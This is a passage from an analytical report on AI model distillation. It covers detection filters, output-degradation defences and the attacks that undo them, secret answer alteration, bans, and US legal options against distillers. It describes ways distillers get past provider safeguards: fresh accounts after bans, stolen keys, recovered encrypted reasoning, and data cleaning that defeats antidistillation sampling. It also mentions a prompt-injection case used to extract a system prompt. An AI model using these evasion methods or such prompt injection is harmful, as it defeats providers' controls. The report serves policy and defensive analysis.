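| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |

Only the 0.1 per cent figure comes from Anthropic, and it is an upper limit. The other numbers are assumptions. The table still shows that if extraction becomes rarer because distillers give up, a larger share of the remaining blocks falls on honest customers, even though the filter is as accurate as before.

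An honest customer who loses one request in a thousand can usually rephrase it and carry on, so the filter is good enough for refusing requests. But it would be a very poor basis for punishing anyone. Counting repeated blocks helps less than one might expect, because a company whose ordinary work resembles extraction will probably trigger the filter repeatedly.

### Making answers less useful for training

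A provider can also alter its answers so that a student model learns less from them. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, but the results so far are mostly discouraging.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine versions of such defences. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and the student was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, coding and general instructions, applied one defence at a time, and trained a new student on each altered set. Three versions paraphrased the answers with increasing freedom, three replaced 5, 15 or 30 per cent of the answers with plausible wrong ones, one removed the reasoning, and two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens.

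To measure the harm to honest users, Jiang scored the altered answers on the same tests as the students and calculated how much of the teacher's original score they lost. The table shows results for the undefended student and four of the nine defences.

| Defence | Student's maths score | Student's coding score | Student's conversation score, out of 10 | Average loss to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
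| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Freest paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only measure that did much harm to the student model, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that code is hard to protect because a working program already contains the logic of its solution. Paraphrasing is perhaps the worst choice, since it introduced errors into the code that honest users received and had almost no effect on the student.

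There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, Jiang gives no score for the student model before any distillation, and says only that it did substantially better in maths than the version trained without reasoning. Second, because that model was already capable, it may have had little to learn from the teacher, leaving little gain for a defence to remove.

The result for removed reasoning is also odd. The altered answers' score in mathematics fell from 78.4 per cent to 12.6 per cent, although Jiang removed the reasoning after the teacher had finished, which should have left the final answers as correct as before. The removal probably lost or garbled many of them, so the student probably did badly partly because it trained on damaged answers. A provider that hides a separate reasoning trace and returns a complete answer should reduce answer quality for its customers much less,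 but may also get less protection than Jiang's figure implies.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger effects from rewriting the teacher's reasoning before the customer sees it. This reportedly cut student accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent while maintaining the teacher's own performance, and in many cases improving it. The paper acknowledges that some of its methods need a lot of computing power and that it mainly tested students that learn by imitating text. Its tests don't cover firms that use the teacher as a grader.

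### Judging a defence by the attacker it assumes

Most of these experiments assume an attacker who makes little effort, asking each question once and training on whatever comes back. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies what the attacker can do. The paper describes an attacker by how many requests they can make (Q), how many different prompts they have (D) and which features of the interface they can use (P).

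They tried this on antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues published in 2025. The method uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate which tokens would make a student worse, then makes the teacher choose those tokens more often. Under the original assumptions, it lowered the student's accuracy on school maths problems by about 40 per cent, but also lowered the teacher's by 20 per cent.

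Under those assumptions, Q and D are both 5,231. With the same number of requests, Libon and colleagues recovered much of the student's lost accuracy just by cleaning the collected text before training. With twice as many requests, they almost eliminated the defence's effect at the three mildest settings. When they also used an interface feature that some providers offer, but that Anthropic has removed from recent Claude models, the defence became nearly useless at every setting they studied, given enough requests.

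They also propose a sensible minimum for Q. If a defence makes the teacher wrong more often, honest users will ask again, so a fair test should allow the attacker at least as many attempts as an honest user needs. If each attempt independently succeeded 70 per cent of the time, a user would need 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts per problem on average. This minimum rises as the defence gets stronger. At the stronger settings, an attacker allowed this many attempts recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

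The study tested one defence on small models, so it doesn't prove that every such method fails. But it gives regulators good reason to distrust a percentage reported without a description of the attacker. The real campaigns used thousands of accounts, so a test that allows one request per prompt represents them poorly. Libon and colleagues warn that a deployed defence whose protection is overstated may be worse than none, because people stop looking for something better.

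Wang and colleagues instead try to make the degradation predictable. Their method is for services that return a numerical score for each possible answer, and it adds random noise with variance σ² to those scores. As σ grows, the chance that the top answer stays on top falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K, where K is the number of possible answers. The provider can therefore choose how accurate a suspicious account's results should be and calculate the noise needed. In tests on more than thirty combinations of model and dataset, the results missed the chosen accuracy by an average of between 0.6 and 1.4 per cent.

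Averaging the responses to M identical queries reduces the variance of fresh noise only to σ²/M, so an attacker needs ten queries for a tenfold reduction. Wang and colleagues state that this limit applies to recovering the scores for one input, not to the number of queries needed to copy a model. The method also has limited use against the campaigns in question, because few leading language models still return such scores.

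They also argue more generally that degrading an account is a milder mistake than banning it, so a provider can reasonably flag accounts more aggressively. Each mistake would be milder, but there would be many more of them. Suppose the filter from the earlier example catches 99 per cent of extraction requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 990 extraction requests and 9,990 honest ones, so about nine in ten of the degraded answers would go to honest customers.

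### Altering answers in secret

The US agencies similarly recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts, so that the distiller gains less. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected*, reports that the advice covers requests judged malicious with high confidence, and that the provider would not tell the user about the changes. The agencies' own summary refers only to "suspected" attempts, which is a much lower threshold.

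Providers have reason to degrade a distiller's answers secretly rather than close the account, because a distiller who loses an account knows at once and opens another. If the answers only get slightly worse, the distiller may go on paying for weeks and may ruin a training run with them. Providers have already tried milder versions of this. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code showing that Anthropic's API silently added invented tool definitions to some sessions. Decoys like these can contaminate a transcript and probably do less harm to the user than a wrong answer.

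But a distiller can detect bad answers more easily than an ordinary customer can. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, Chinese firms use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. A small business that uses Claude for its accounts probably has no such system. In Jiang's experiment, replacing 30 per cent of answers with wrong ones reduced the accuracy of the maths answers that users received by 23.5 per cent, but reduced the student model's maths score by under 2 per cent. A provider would alter answers only for accounts it suspects, but the honest customers among them would suffer most of the harm.

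The suspected accounts also carry requests from resellers' ordinary customers and from Moonshot's unwitting users. If a provider deliberately gives these accounts flawed answers, the errors could end up in the software or medical decisions of people who have nothing to do with distillation.

Secrecy also removes the main way of correcting mistakes, which is customer complaints. Unlike an error message, a subtly wrong answer doesn't show the customer that there is anything to complain about. If the practice became known, every customer with a strange result would have to wonder whether it was deliberate.

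Secretly altering outputs on suspicion alone therefore seems hard to defend. A provider that is nearly certain a customer is distilling its model could usually just close the account, and the remaining argument for secrecy is that it wastes more of the distiller's money. That might justify decoys or withheld reasoning in a few well-documented cases, but not giving wrong answers to everyone a classifier flags.

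### Limits, charges and bans

Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning. Since 24 September 2026 it has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. 许 reports that the aim is to make repeated attempts expensive. A distiller using stolen payment cards would pay nothing, however. Anthropic admits that legitimate users who trigger the filter also pay. They would pay about half of these charges under the assumptions of the first example, if all requests cost the same.

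The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after it began. Speed matters because the distiller keeps any text collected before the ban. But a fast ban leaves little time to check whether the customer was in fact distilling.

A recent complaint, if true, shows what can go wrong. On 24 November 2026 an anonymous user of the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused his company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. He said the company trained no models at all, and he suspected that its automated tests, which run whenever it changes its AI settings, had triggered the accusation. Cornelißen stresses that nothing in the story is confirmed. The user did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November.

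The explanation is at least plausible, because tests of this kind send many similar requests automatically and store the answers, and distillation looks the same to the provider. Several people on the forum suspected a stolen key instead. An innocent company could perhaps defend itself with its own usage records, and Cornelißen recommends keeping separate keys for testing and for live products. But the company would still have trouble proving in a day that it had not trained a model.

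### What the October figure measures

Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new safeguards have reduced "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" by 90 to 99 per cent, according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

So the figure covers reasoning but omits ordinary answers, which a firm can also train on, and the use of Claude to grade another model's work, where the useful product may be a single score. It can include only the extraction that Anthropic detects, so a distiller who became better at hiding would look the same as one who had stopped. It also measures what was extracted from Claude, which may be quite different from how much worse the resulting student models are.

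The range is also wide, with between a hundredth and a tenth of the earlier flow remaining. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over three months. The same reduction would have left between 1.5 and 15 million of these, and the higher number is almost as many as in all the campaigns Anthropic reported in February combined.

Even so, this is the best evidence that private enforcement can work. By October, Anthropic had cut the extraction of its most valuable data at least tenfold, by its own count, without any new law. Eight months earlier, it had written that the "window to act is narrow" and called for rapid, coordinated action by industry and governments. The result weakens the argument that companies are helpless without legislation, unless the distillers have gone elsewhere.

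### What one company cannot fix

The distillers may well have moved to other providers. The agencies report that the campaigns run across several providers and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. Anthropic expects distillers to turn to models with weaker protection if other companies do not follow its example. No one has published a measurement of how much of the blocked collection has moved, but the amount matters. Suppose a distiller had collected everything from Claude, Anthropic cut this by 95 per cent, and the distiller replaced 80 per cent of the loss with another provider's outputs. It would then be collecting only 19 per cent less than before. The other provider's model might be a slightly worse teacher, which is some gain, but the effect on the distiller's models could be small.

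Each provider also sees only part of a campaign, and cloud platforms and resellers see other parts. Traffic that looks modest to each of three companies might look very suspicious if they could combine their records. The agencies recommend comparing activity across providers, cloud platforms and resellers, which no company can do alone.

Purchased conversation logs are even harder to control because the buyer never contacts the provider. Anthropic's account check should make the encrypted reasoning in a resold transcript useless to the buyer, but the visible answers remain readable, and nothing in Claude's API can stop one company from selling them to another. Watermarks may later help show where such text came from, but *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* points out that they do not prevent distillation.

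Finally, distillers are often paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing their traffic, which came to trillions of tokens. It has not said how much, but at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. The company also has to build the defences and deal with honest developers affected by them.

Anthropic acknowledges that these incentives favour doing nothing. It has an interest in saying so, since it wants its competitors to accept the same costs, but the reasoning is sound. A provider that turns distillers away loses all their payments, while every US developer, including one that takes the business instead, benefits when Chinese rivals slow down. The provider with the most to gain from that business is likely to be a smaller one with too few customers, which may also be the least able to afford good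 defences.

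## What a model provider can do in court

A lawsuit could make a distiller pay for what it collected, which a filter or a ban cannot do. But as of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have sued another over distillation, so lawyers have to infer the legal position from related cases. Those cases suggest that a provider would probably win on breach of contract and could well win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, but neither claim is likely to bring in much money. Trade-secret law offers far more money but is much harder to use.

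### Breach of contract

A provider suing for breach of contract has to show that the defendant accepted the contract and broke it, that the provider kept its own side, and that the breach caused a loss. The breach is the easiest of these to prove. Jensen (2025), in *Protecting Our Edge*, told a House subcommittee that traditional infringement claims over distillation would be challenging "beyond a breach of contract".

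The provider may not need to prove that the defendant trained a model. Anthropic's rules also forbid unauthorised resale, use by Chinese companies and new accounts opened to get around a ban, and its logs are good evidence of all three. If the provider does allege training, it should expect what Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, calls the validation defence. The defendant says it used the answers only to check its own model, as Musk said of xAI, and the provider's logs may not disprove this. This defence is weaker against Anthropic than against a company that forbids only training, because Anthropic's Commercial Terms forbid any use of Claude to build a competing product.

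Extraction campaigns use false names, so the provider may not know whom to sue. US courts let a plaintiff sue unnamed "Does" and then, with a judge's permission, subpoena payment processors, web hosts and email services to identify them. Microsoft filed such a suit in December 2024 against a group that had used API keys stolen from customers to sell access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and two months later Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The group's customers wanted forbidden images rather than training data, but the group operated much like a proxy reseller.

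Even if the provider finds the reseller, the developer behind it can say that it never agreed to the provider's terms. The provider could answer that the reseller acted as the developer's agent, or that the developer knowingly induced the reseller to break its contract, which is a separate wrong. Either argument needs evidence of dealings between the reseller and the developer, and they probably hold most of it themselves.

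Damages are a bigger problem. A court awards enough to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. A distiller that kept Anthropic's terms would not have used Claude for this purpose, and Anthropic would have gone without its fees. Take the earlier assumed price of $10 per million tokens, and suppose that a trillion tokens cost Anthropic $6 million to generate. The breach then left the company $4 million better off, before counting any harm from the rival model. (If the distiller paid with stolen cards and the banks reversed the charges, Anthropic would have lost the $6 million.)

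Any large award would therefore have to be for profits lost when customers left for the rival. Anthropic would need to show how much distillation improved the rival's model and how many customers switched because of that improvement. Nobody has good evidence on the first point, let alone the second. Courts award lost profits only when the plaintiff can prove them with reasonable certainty and the defendant could have foreseen them. Many commercial contracts also exclude lost profits, and a provider that wrote such a clause to protect both sides would be bound by it.

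A provider could instead set the damages for a breach in its terms. The social network X sets them at $15,000 per million posts for anyone who collects more than a million in a day without permission. Courts generally enforce such clauses only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss. At X's rate, the damages for the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would be less than $2.3 million, which would hardly deter a company of that size.

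A court order to stop using a distilled model might help a provider more than damages would. The closest contract case is *Fastcase v. Alexi*, which the legal research company Fastcase filed in November 2025. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, Fastcase alleges that Alexi, a legal AI company, broke a 2021 licence by training a commercial research product on Fastcase's database. LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks* reports that Fastcase wants the court to order the destruction of Alexi's trained data and model weights. Alexi denies any breach. Such an order could ruin a developer that keeps its weights private, but it would achieve little against an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

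Early in the case, Alexi asked for emergency relief because it no longer had Fastcase's updated data. Proskauer reports that the court refused in December 2025, calling the harm "too speculative". A court could easily refuse emergency relief for the same reason to a business that a provider wrongly bans for distillation.

A distiller's best defence to a contract claim is probably pre-emption. The federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright. Courts disagree about when a promise not to copy is equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that restricted commercial use of telephone listings, which copyright probably did not protect, because a contract binds only the people who accept it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim that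 Google had copied song lyrics in breach of a website's terms. A federal judge in California went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), finding that X could not use its terms to create what amounted to a private copyright system over its users' posts.

OpenAI's position resembles X's, because OpenAI assigns its customers whatever rights it has in the text they receive. Copyright law could therefore pre-empt a claim that a customer trained on that text. Claims that the customer lied about its identity or resold access are much safer, because copyright law has no equivalent to them. This is another reason for a provider to sue over access and leave out the training.

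### Copyright and patent

A copyright plaintiff must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied protected expression. Providers don't own a copyright in a model's outputs, because US copyright requires a human author and the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine cannot be one. A customer who adds enough of their own writing may own part of the result, but that gives the provider no claim. The provider may own a copyright in its software, but a distiller never sees the software. Karim (2026) asks in *Stealing the mind of a machine* whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody owns the outputs. It is hard to see how it could be theft under copyright law.

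The recent decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* may help providers less than it first appears to. Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw, which includes the company's own annotations on court opinions. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, Ross hired lawyers to rewrite the annotations and trained its search tool on the results. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled that this was not fair use, the defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) notes that the court distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI.

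The ruling weakens the fair use defence, which distillers do not yet need because it matters only once the plaintiff has a copyright to enforce. Thomson Reuters had one because human editors wrote the annotations, but no human wrote Claude's answers. If Congress or a court did create a copyright in model outputs, *ROSS* would make it harder for a distiller to argue that training a direct competitor was fair use. A distiller training a language model could still rely on the court's distinction between Ross's tool and generative AI.

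A claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing digital locks, seems more promising but would probably fail for lack of a copyright. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, and two of the firms it accuses extracted it. But the DMCA protects only locks on copyrighted works, and reasoning that a model wrote for itself has no human author, which copyright requires. At least one court has also read the statute narrowly. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* describes a December 2025 ruling that crawling a website against the instructions in its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go, does not count as circumvention. Encryption is a far more serious barrier than such a file, so this ruling is probably a smaller obstacle than the missing copyright.

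To infringe a patent, a distiller has to make, use or sell the patented invention, but a student model can have a completely different design from its teacher. Sokhansanj adds that the leading AI companies have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents. To bring such a claim, a provider would need a patent on something the distiller does in its own training, and would then have to find out whether the distiller was doing it.

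### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who wrongfully acquired, used or disclosed it, usually by "improper means". The information must be valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. The Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means, which fits false accounts well. It exempts reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works.

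Providers have difficulty identifying the trade secret that was taken. Tishler thinks model weights and training methods easily qualify as trade secrets, but distillation does not give anyone the weights, and ordinary answers are available to anyone with an account. Mayer Brown's *Trade Secrets Emerge As Path For Cos. To Protect AI Works* notes that a system built to respond to requests can also be made, through requests, to reveal confidential information.

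Hidden reasoning is the best candidate for a trade-secret claim. In July 2026 Sokhansanj wrote that the legal position would be different if distillers could obtain full, non-public reasoning chains, but that there was no evidence that they could. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered such chains. If its account is right, this part of the claim is now much stronger than he thought. Encryption is a reasonable measure even though it failed, since the Act does not require perfect security. Anthropic's experiment with student models is some evidence that the chains are valuable.

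The claim would cover only the hidden text, however. Alibaba reportedly collected reasoning that Claude had written out in its visible answers. Although its campaign was much larger than DeepSeek's, Alibaba may therefore be harder to sue for trade-secret theft.

Providers would like to claim something broader, the model's overall ability as it appears across millions of answers. Their best authority is the Eleventh Circuit's 2020 decision in *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife offered life-insurance quotes from its database on a public website, and the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. Each quote was public, but the court held that collecting so many by machine could still be improper. It reasoned that Compulife had given the world permission to take "as many quotes as is humanly possible", and a robot could take far more. In 2024 the same court upheld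 a finding that the defendants had stolen trade secrets.

Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj doubts it, because Compulife had a proprietary database and also alleged that the defendants had copied its code. Sokhansanj's view seems stronger. Compulife's implied permission covered what a person could do by hand, but an API is meant for software, and Anthropic charges for its use by the token, so volume alone can hardly make the collection improper. Claude also generates each answer on request, so there is no stored table of answers for the distiller to copy.

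Tishler calls it an open question whether a ban in the terms of service defeats the reverse-engineering exception. A provider can argue that it sold only controlled access, so a distiller is extracting something the provider never released. The distiller can reply that customers have always studied the products they pay for, and that breaking a promise about how to use public answers does not make those answers secret. The distiller's argument fits the statute better, at least where the distiller used its own name.

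The closest thing to a test came from OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose AI answers doctors' medical questions. In 2025 it sued three competitors, Pathway Medical, Doximity and Veracity Health. It accused Pathway of "prompt injection", a form of jailbreaking in which a user writes requests that trick a model into revealing what it should keep hidden. The alleged target was the system prompt, the standing instructions that steer the model. OpenEvidence called it one of its "crown jewels", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that Pathway allegedly gained access by impersonating a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida.

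The first two suits to end produced no ruling on the merits. OpenEvidence dropped its case against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled with Veracity about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). Sokhansanj mentions an unnamed jailbreaking suit that settled before a ruling on the merits, probably the Veracity case. Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the third suit, accusing OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", and the two companies were still litigating that November (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*).

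Even a clear win for OpenEvidence would have helped Anthropic only a little. A court can compare a system prompt with what the defendant took, because the prompt is a document that existed before the attack, but a model's general coding ability is much harder to present as evidence.

A plaintiff must also describe what the defendant itself did wrong. xAI failed to do this when it accused OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal code. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for the second time, without leave to amend. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Anthropic should find it easier to describe what DeepSeek did, since it says it can trace requests to particular researchers there.

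Lawyers keep returning to trade secrets because of the remedies available. A court can ban further use of the secret and award the plaintiff's losses together with the defendant's gains, or set a reasonable royalty instead. For wilful theft, it can award up to twice that amount on top. The defendant's gains are especially important in distillation cases because the provider could point to the research costs a distiller saved without having to trace lost customers. The government can also impose sanctions for trade-secret theft, so a broad definition of a trade secret would affect far more than private suits.

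If courts treated learned ability as a trade secret, many American companies could also face claims over models they downloaded in good faith, because liability extends to anyone who uses a secret and "had reason to know" that someone had taken it improperly. Tishler imagines a start-up that builds on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled it in breach of another company's terms. After so many public accusations, a start-up using Kimi K3 might struggle to claim it had no reason to know.

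### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The CFAA makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It is mainly a criminal statute, but a company can sue if the violation cost it at least $5,000 in a year. Investigating a network of thousands of accounts would easily cost that much.

Some courts long read the Act to cover people who had permission to use a computer but used it for a purpose its owner had forbidden. The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because liability depends on whether a person may access the information at all, not on why they access it.

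Like Van Buren, a customer who opens an account honestly and trains a rival model on the answers has permission to access the system but uses it for a forbidden purpose. The provider can sue for breach of contract, but under *Van Buren* it will probably lose a CFAA claim.

This changes when someone uses false credentials. Sokhansanj explains that in *United States v. Cuomo*, the defendants got past the login on a public state website by entering other people's credentials, then extracted protected records. The Second Circuit upheld their convictions. A distiller that uses stolen API keys does much the same thing.

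The most useful precedent on evading a ban is probably *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), decided by the Ninth Circuit. That court covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Power collected data from Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook demanded by letter that Power stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued. The court held that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability under the Act, but that Power acted without authorisation once Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission.

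An extraction campaign that opens new accounts after every ban looks very similar. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, says campaigns that use thousands of fraudulent accounts to defeat access controls likely violate the CFAA, but warns that the government often cannot enforce a prosecution of people abroad.

The provider would still have to show that the ban applied to the firm and that the firm knew about it. If Anthropic closes an account in the name of an invented student, Moonshot can say that nobody told it to stay away. Anthropic could easily address this by writing to Moonshot by name and withdrawing permission from the company and anyone acting for it. Its general ban on Chinese companies is less reliable because it appears in the terms of service, and *Van Buren* expressly left open whether a contract clause can count as a gate or whether the gate has to be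 technical. Identity checks help because a firm that submits false documents has got past an actual barrier.

The Act does not cover every distiller. SenseTime reportedly bought transcripts from data vendors, so it may never have accessed Anthropic's computers. If a developer used a proxy reseller, the provider would have to show that the developer directed the access or knew how the reseller got it.

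A provider could again recover little money under the CFAA. The losses the Act covers are the costs of investigating the intrusion, repairing systems and dealing with interrupted service. *Van Buren* tied these losses to technological harm, so a court is unlikely to add the value of a rival's improved model. A provider would sue under the CFAA mostly for a court order and for the threat of prosecution under the Act.

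### Why no provider has sued

In February 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that Anthropic had not announced lawsuits against the three firms it had just accused. None appears to have followed, even after the much larger accusations in June and September. Anthropic has instead turned to Washington for help, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

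An American judgment may be worth little against defendants in China, but that cannot be the full explanation, because at least one possible defendant is American. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) describes allegations that xAI kept training its Grok models on Claude's outputs after Anthropic cut off its access in January, possibly by using personal accounts and Blackbox AI, a coding service. If this is true, xAI knew about the cut-off and evaded it, which is close to the facts of *Power Ventures*. A software vendor's blog says that Anthropic did sue, but no news report appears to confirm it.

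A lawsuit would also expose the provider to scrutiny. A defendant could demand the logs and detection methods that Anthropic has kept out of its public reports. It would also ask how Anthropic trained Claude, and the answers could embarrass the company. Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. In a newer suit, music publishers allege that it scraped licensed lyrics websites, including Musixmatch, whose user agreement forbids scraping (Fortune, 2026).

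Perhaps the most awkward difficulty for Anthropic is its own defence against Reddit, which has sued it for scraping users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms. Anthropic has argued that copyright law pre-empts Reddit's claims, and a distiller sued by Anthropic would make the same argument. None of this would necessarily defeat a suit, since courts usually disregard a plaintiff's misconduct unless it is closely tied to the dispute. But a company that markets itself as trustworthy may not want to publicly oppose an argument it has made in its own defence.

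Providers may also prefer the present uncertainty to a ruling. Variant's *License to Distill* reads Anthropic's public report as saying, in effect, that distilling its models is illegal. Until a court rules, companies can keep describing distillation as theft when they ask Congress for help. If a judge held that anyone may train on a model's answers unless they lied to get them, distillers would know how to stay within the law. Technical safeguards also work faster than almost any federal lawsuit, if Anthropic's October figures are right.

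The table compares the claims for a campaign like those Anthropic described in September.

| Claim | Provider's strongest fact | Main obstacle | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Logs showing resale and accounts opened to evade bans | Proving a loss, and pre-emption if the claim concerns training | Court order, modest damages |
| Copyright | Large-scale copying of Claude's text | The text has no human author | None |
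| Patent | None made public | A student need not use the patented invention | None |
| Trade secret | Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered encrypted reasoning | Ordinary answers are not secret, and reverse engineering is lawful | Court order and the defendant's gains, up to tripled if wilful |
| CFAA | New false accounts or stolen keys after a ban | Showing that the firm knew it had lost permission | Court order and investigation costs, with possible prosecution |

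## Deciding whether a public rule is justified

A public rule is justified only if it prevents harm to people other than the providers, the providers cannot prevent that harm themselves, and the rule does less damage than the harm it prevents. The providers' weak legal position does not by itself justify a new law, since businesses often suffer losses that no court will compensate.

Some measures need a stronger reason than others. Letting companies exchange details of suspicious accounts imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, so modest evidence is enough. Sanctions and criminal bans need much better evidence, because sanctions can cut a firm off from suppliers around the world and a criminal ban could apply to people who never saw a provider's terms.

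### Whether penalties would deter distillers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that detection without credible enforcement is unlikely to change distillers' behaviour. The accused firms presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service and went ahead because the consequences they expected were trivial compared with the value of what they collected. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* similarly calls private defences "triage".

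Resellers' accounts fit this argument. CloseAI, which resells access to US models, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank.)

The penalty needed to deter a distillation campaign depends on how profitable the campaign is and how likely punishment is. Suppose a campaign is worth B to a firm and costs C, and the firm faces a penalty F with probability p. If the firm keeps the benefit even when punished, its expected gain is B − C − pF, so it has no financial reason to go ahead once F exceeds (B − C)/p. For a campaign worth $100 million that costs $5 million, the penalty must exceed $950 million if the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, but only $190 million if the chance is 50 per cent. Better detection and heavier penalties are therefore partial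 substitutes.

The required penalty falls if punishment also takes away the benefit, for example by keeping the distilled model off the market. It falls much further if the provider's own defences make the campaign less valuable.

| Chance of punishment | Firm keeps the full benefit | Punishment removes the benefit | Defences cut the benefit to $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $950 million | $850 million | $150 million |
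| 25% | $380 million | $280 million | $60 million |
| 50% | $190 million | $90 million | $30 million |

The chance of punishment is easy to overestimate because it is the product of several other chances. Suppose a provider has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a campaign and a 70 per cent chance of tracing it to the right firm. Suppose also that the government acts on 40 per cent of the traced cases and that half of its penalties hurt the firm. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 11 per cent. Perfect detection would raise it only to 14 per cent, whereas a government that acted twice as often would raise it to 22 per cent. So far the government has hardly acted. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. The list, kept by the Commerce Department,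 names foreign parties to whom controlled US exports need a licence.

IAPS seems right that bans alone do not deter. But its argument leaves out that a good filter can reduce the benefit until the campaign is hardly worth running, as the last column of the table shows. Zhipu's recent delay is some evidence of this. The company planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and had not done so by the 26th. A person familiar with the matter partly attributed the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is one anonymous source, and a delayed firm may still be trying to distill. Still, the safeguards seem to have helped delay Zhipu's model without any government penalty.

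Zhipu's case also complicates the argument for sanctions. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic says the company was extracting from Claude about eighteen months later. The listing was for other conduct, so Zhipu could not have avoided it by leaving Claude alone. But the government cannot deter a firm by threatening a penalty it has already imposed. The Center for Data Innovation also worries that state-backed distillers may accept sanctions and carry on distilling.

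### Whether companies need a law to work together

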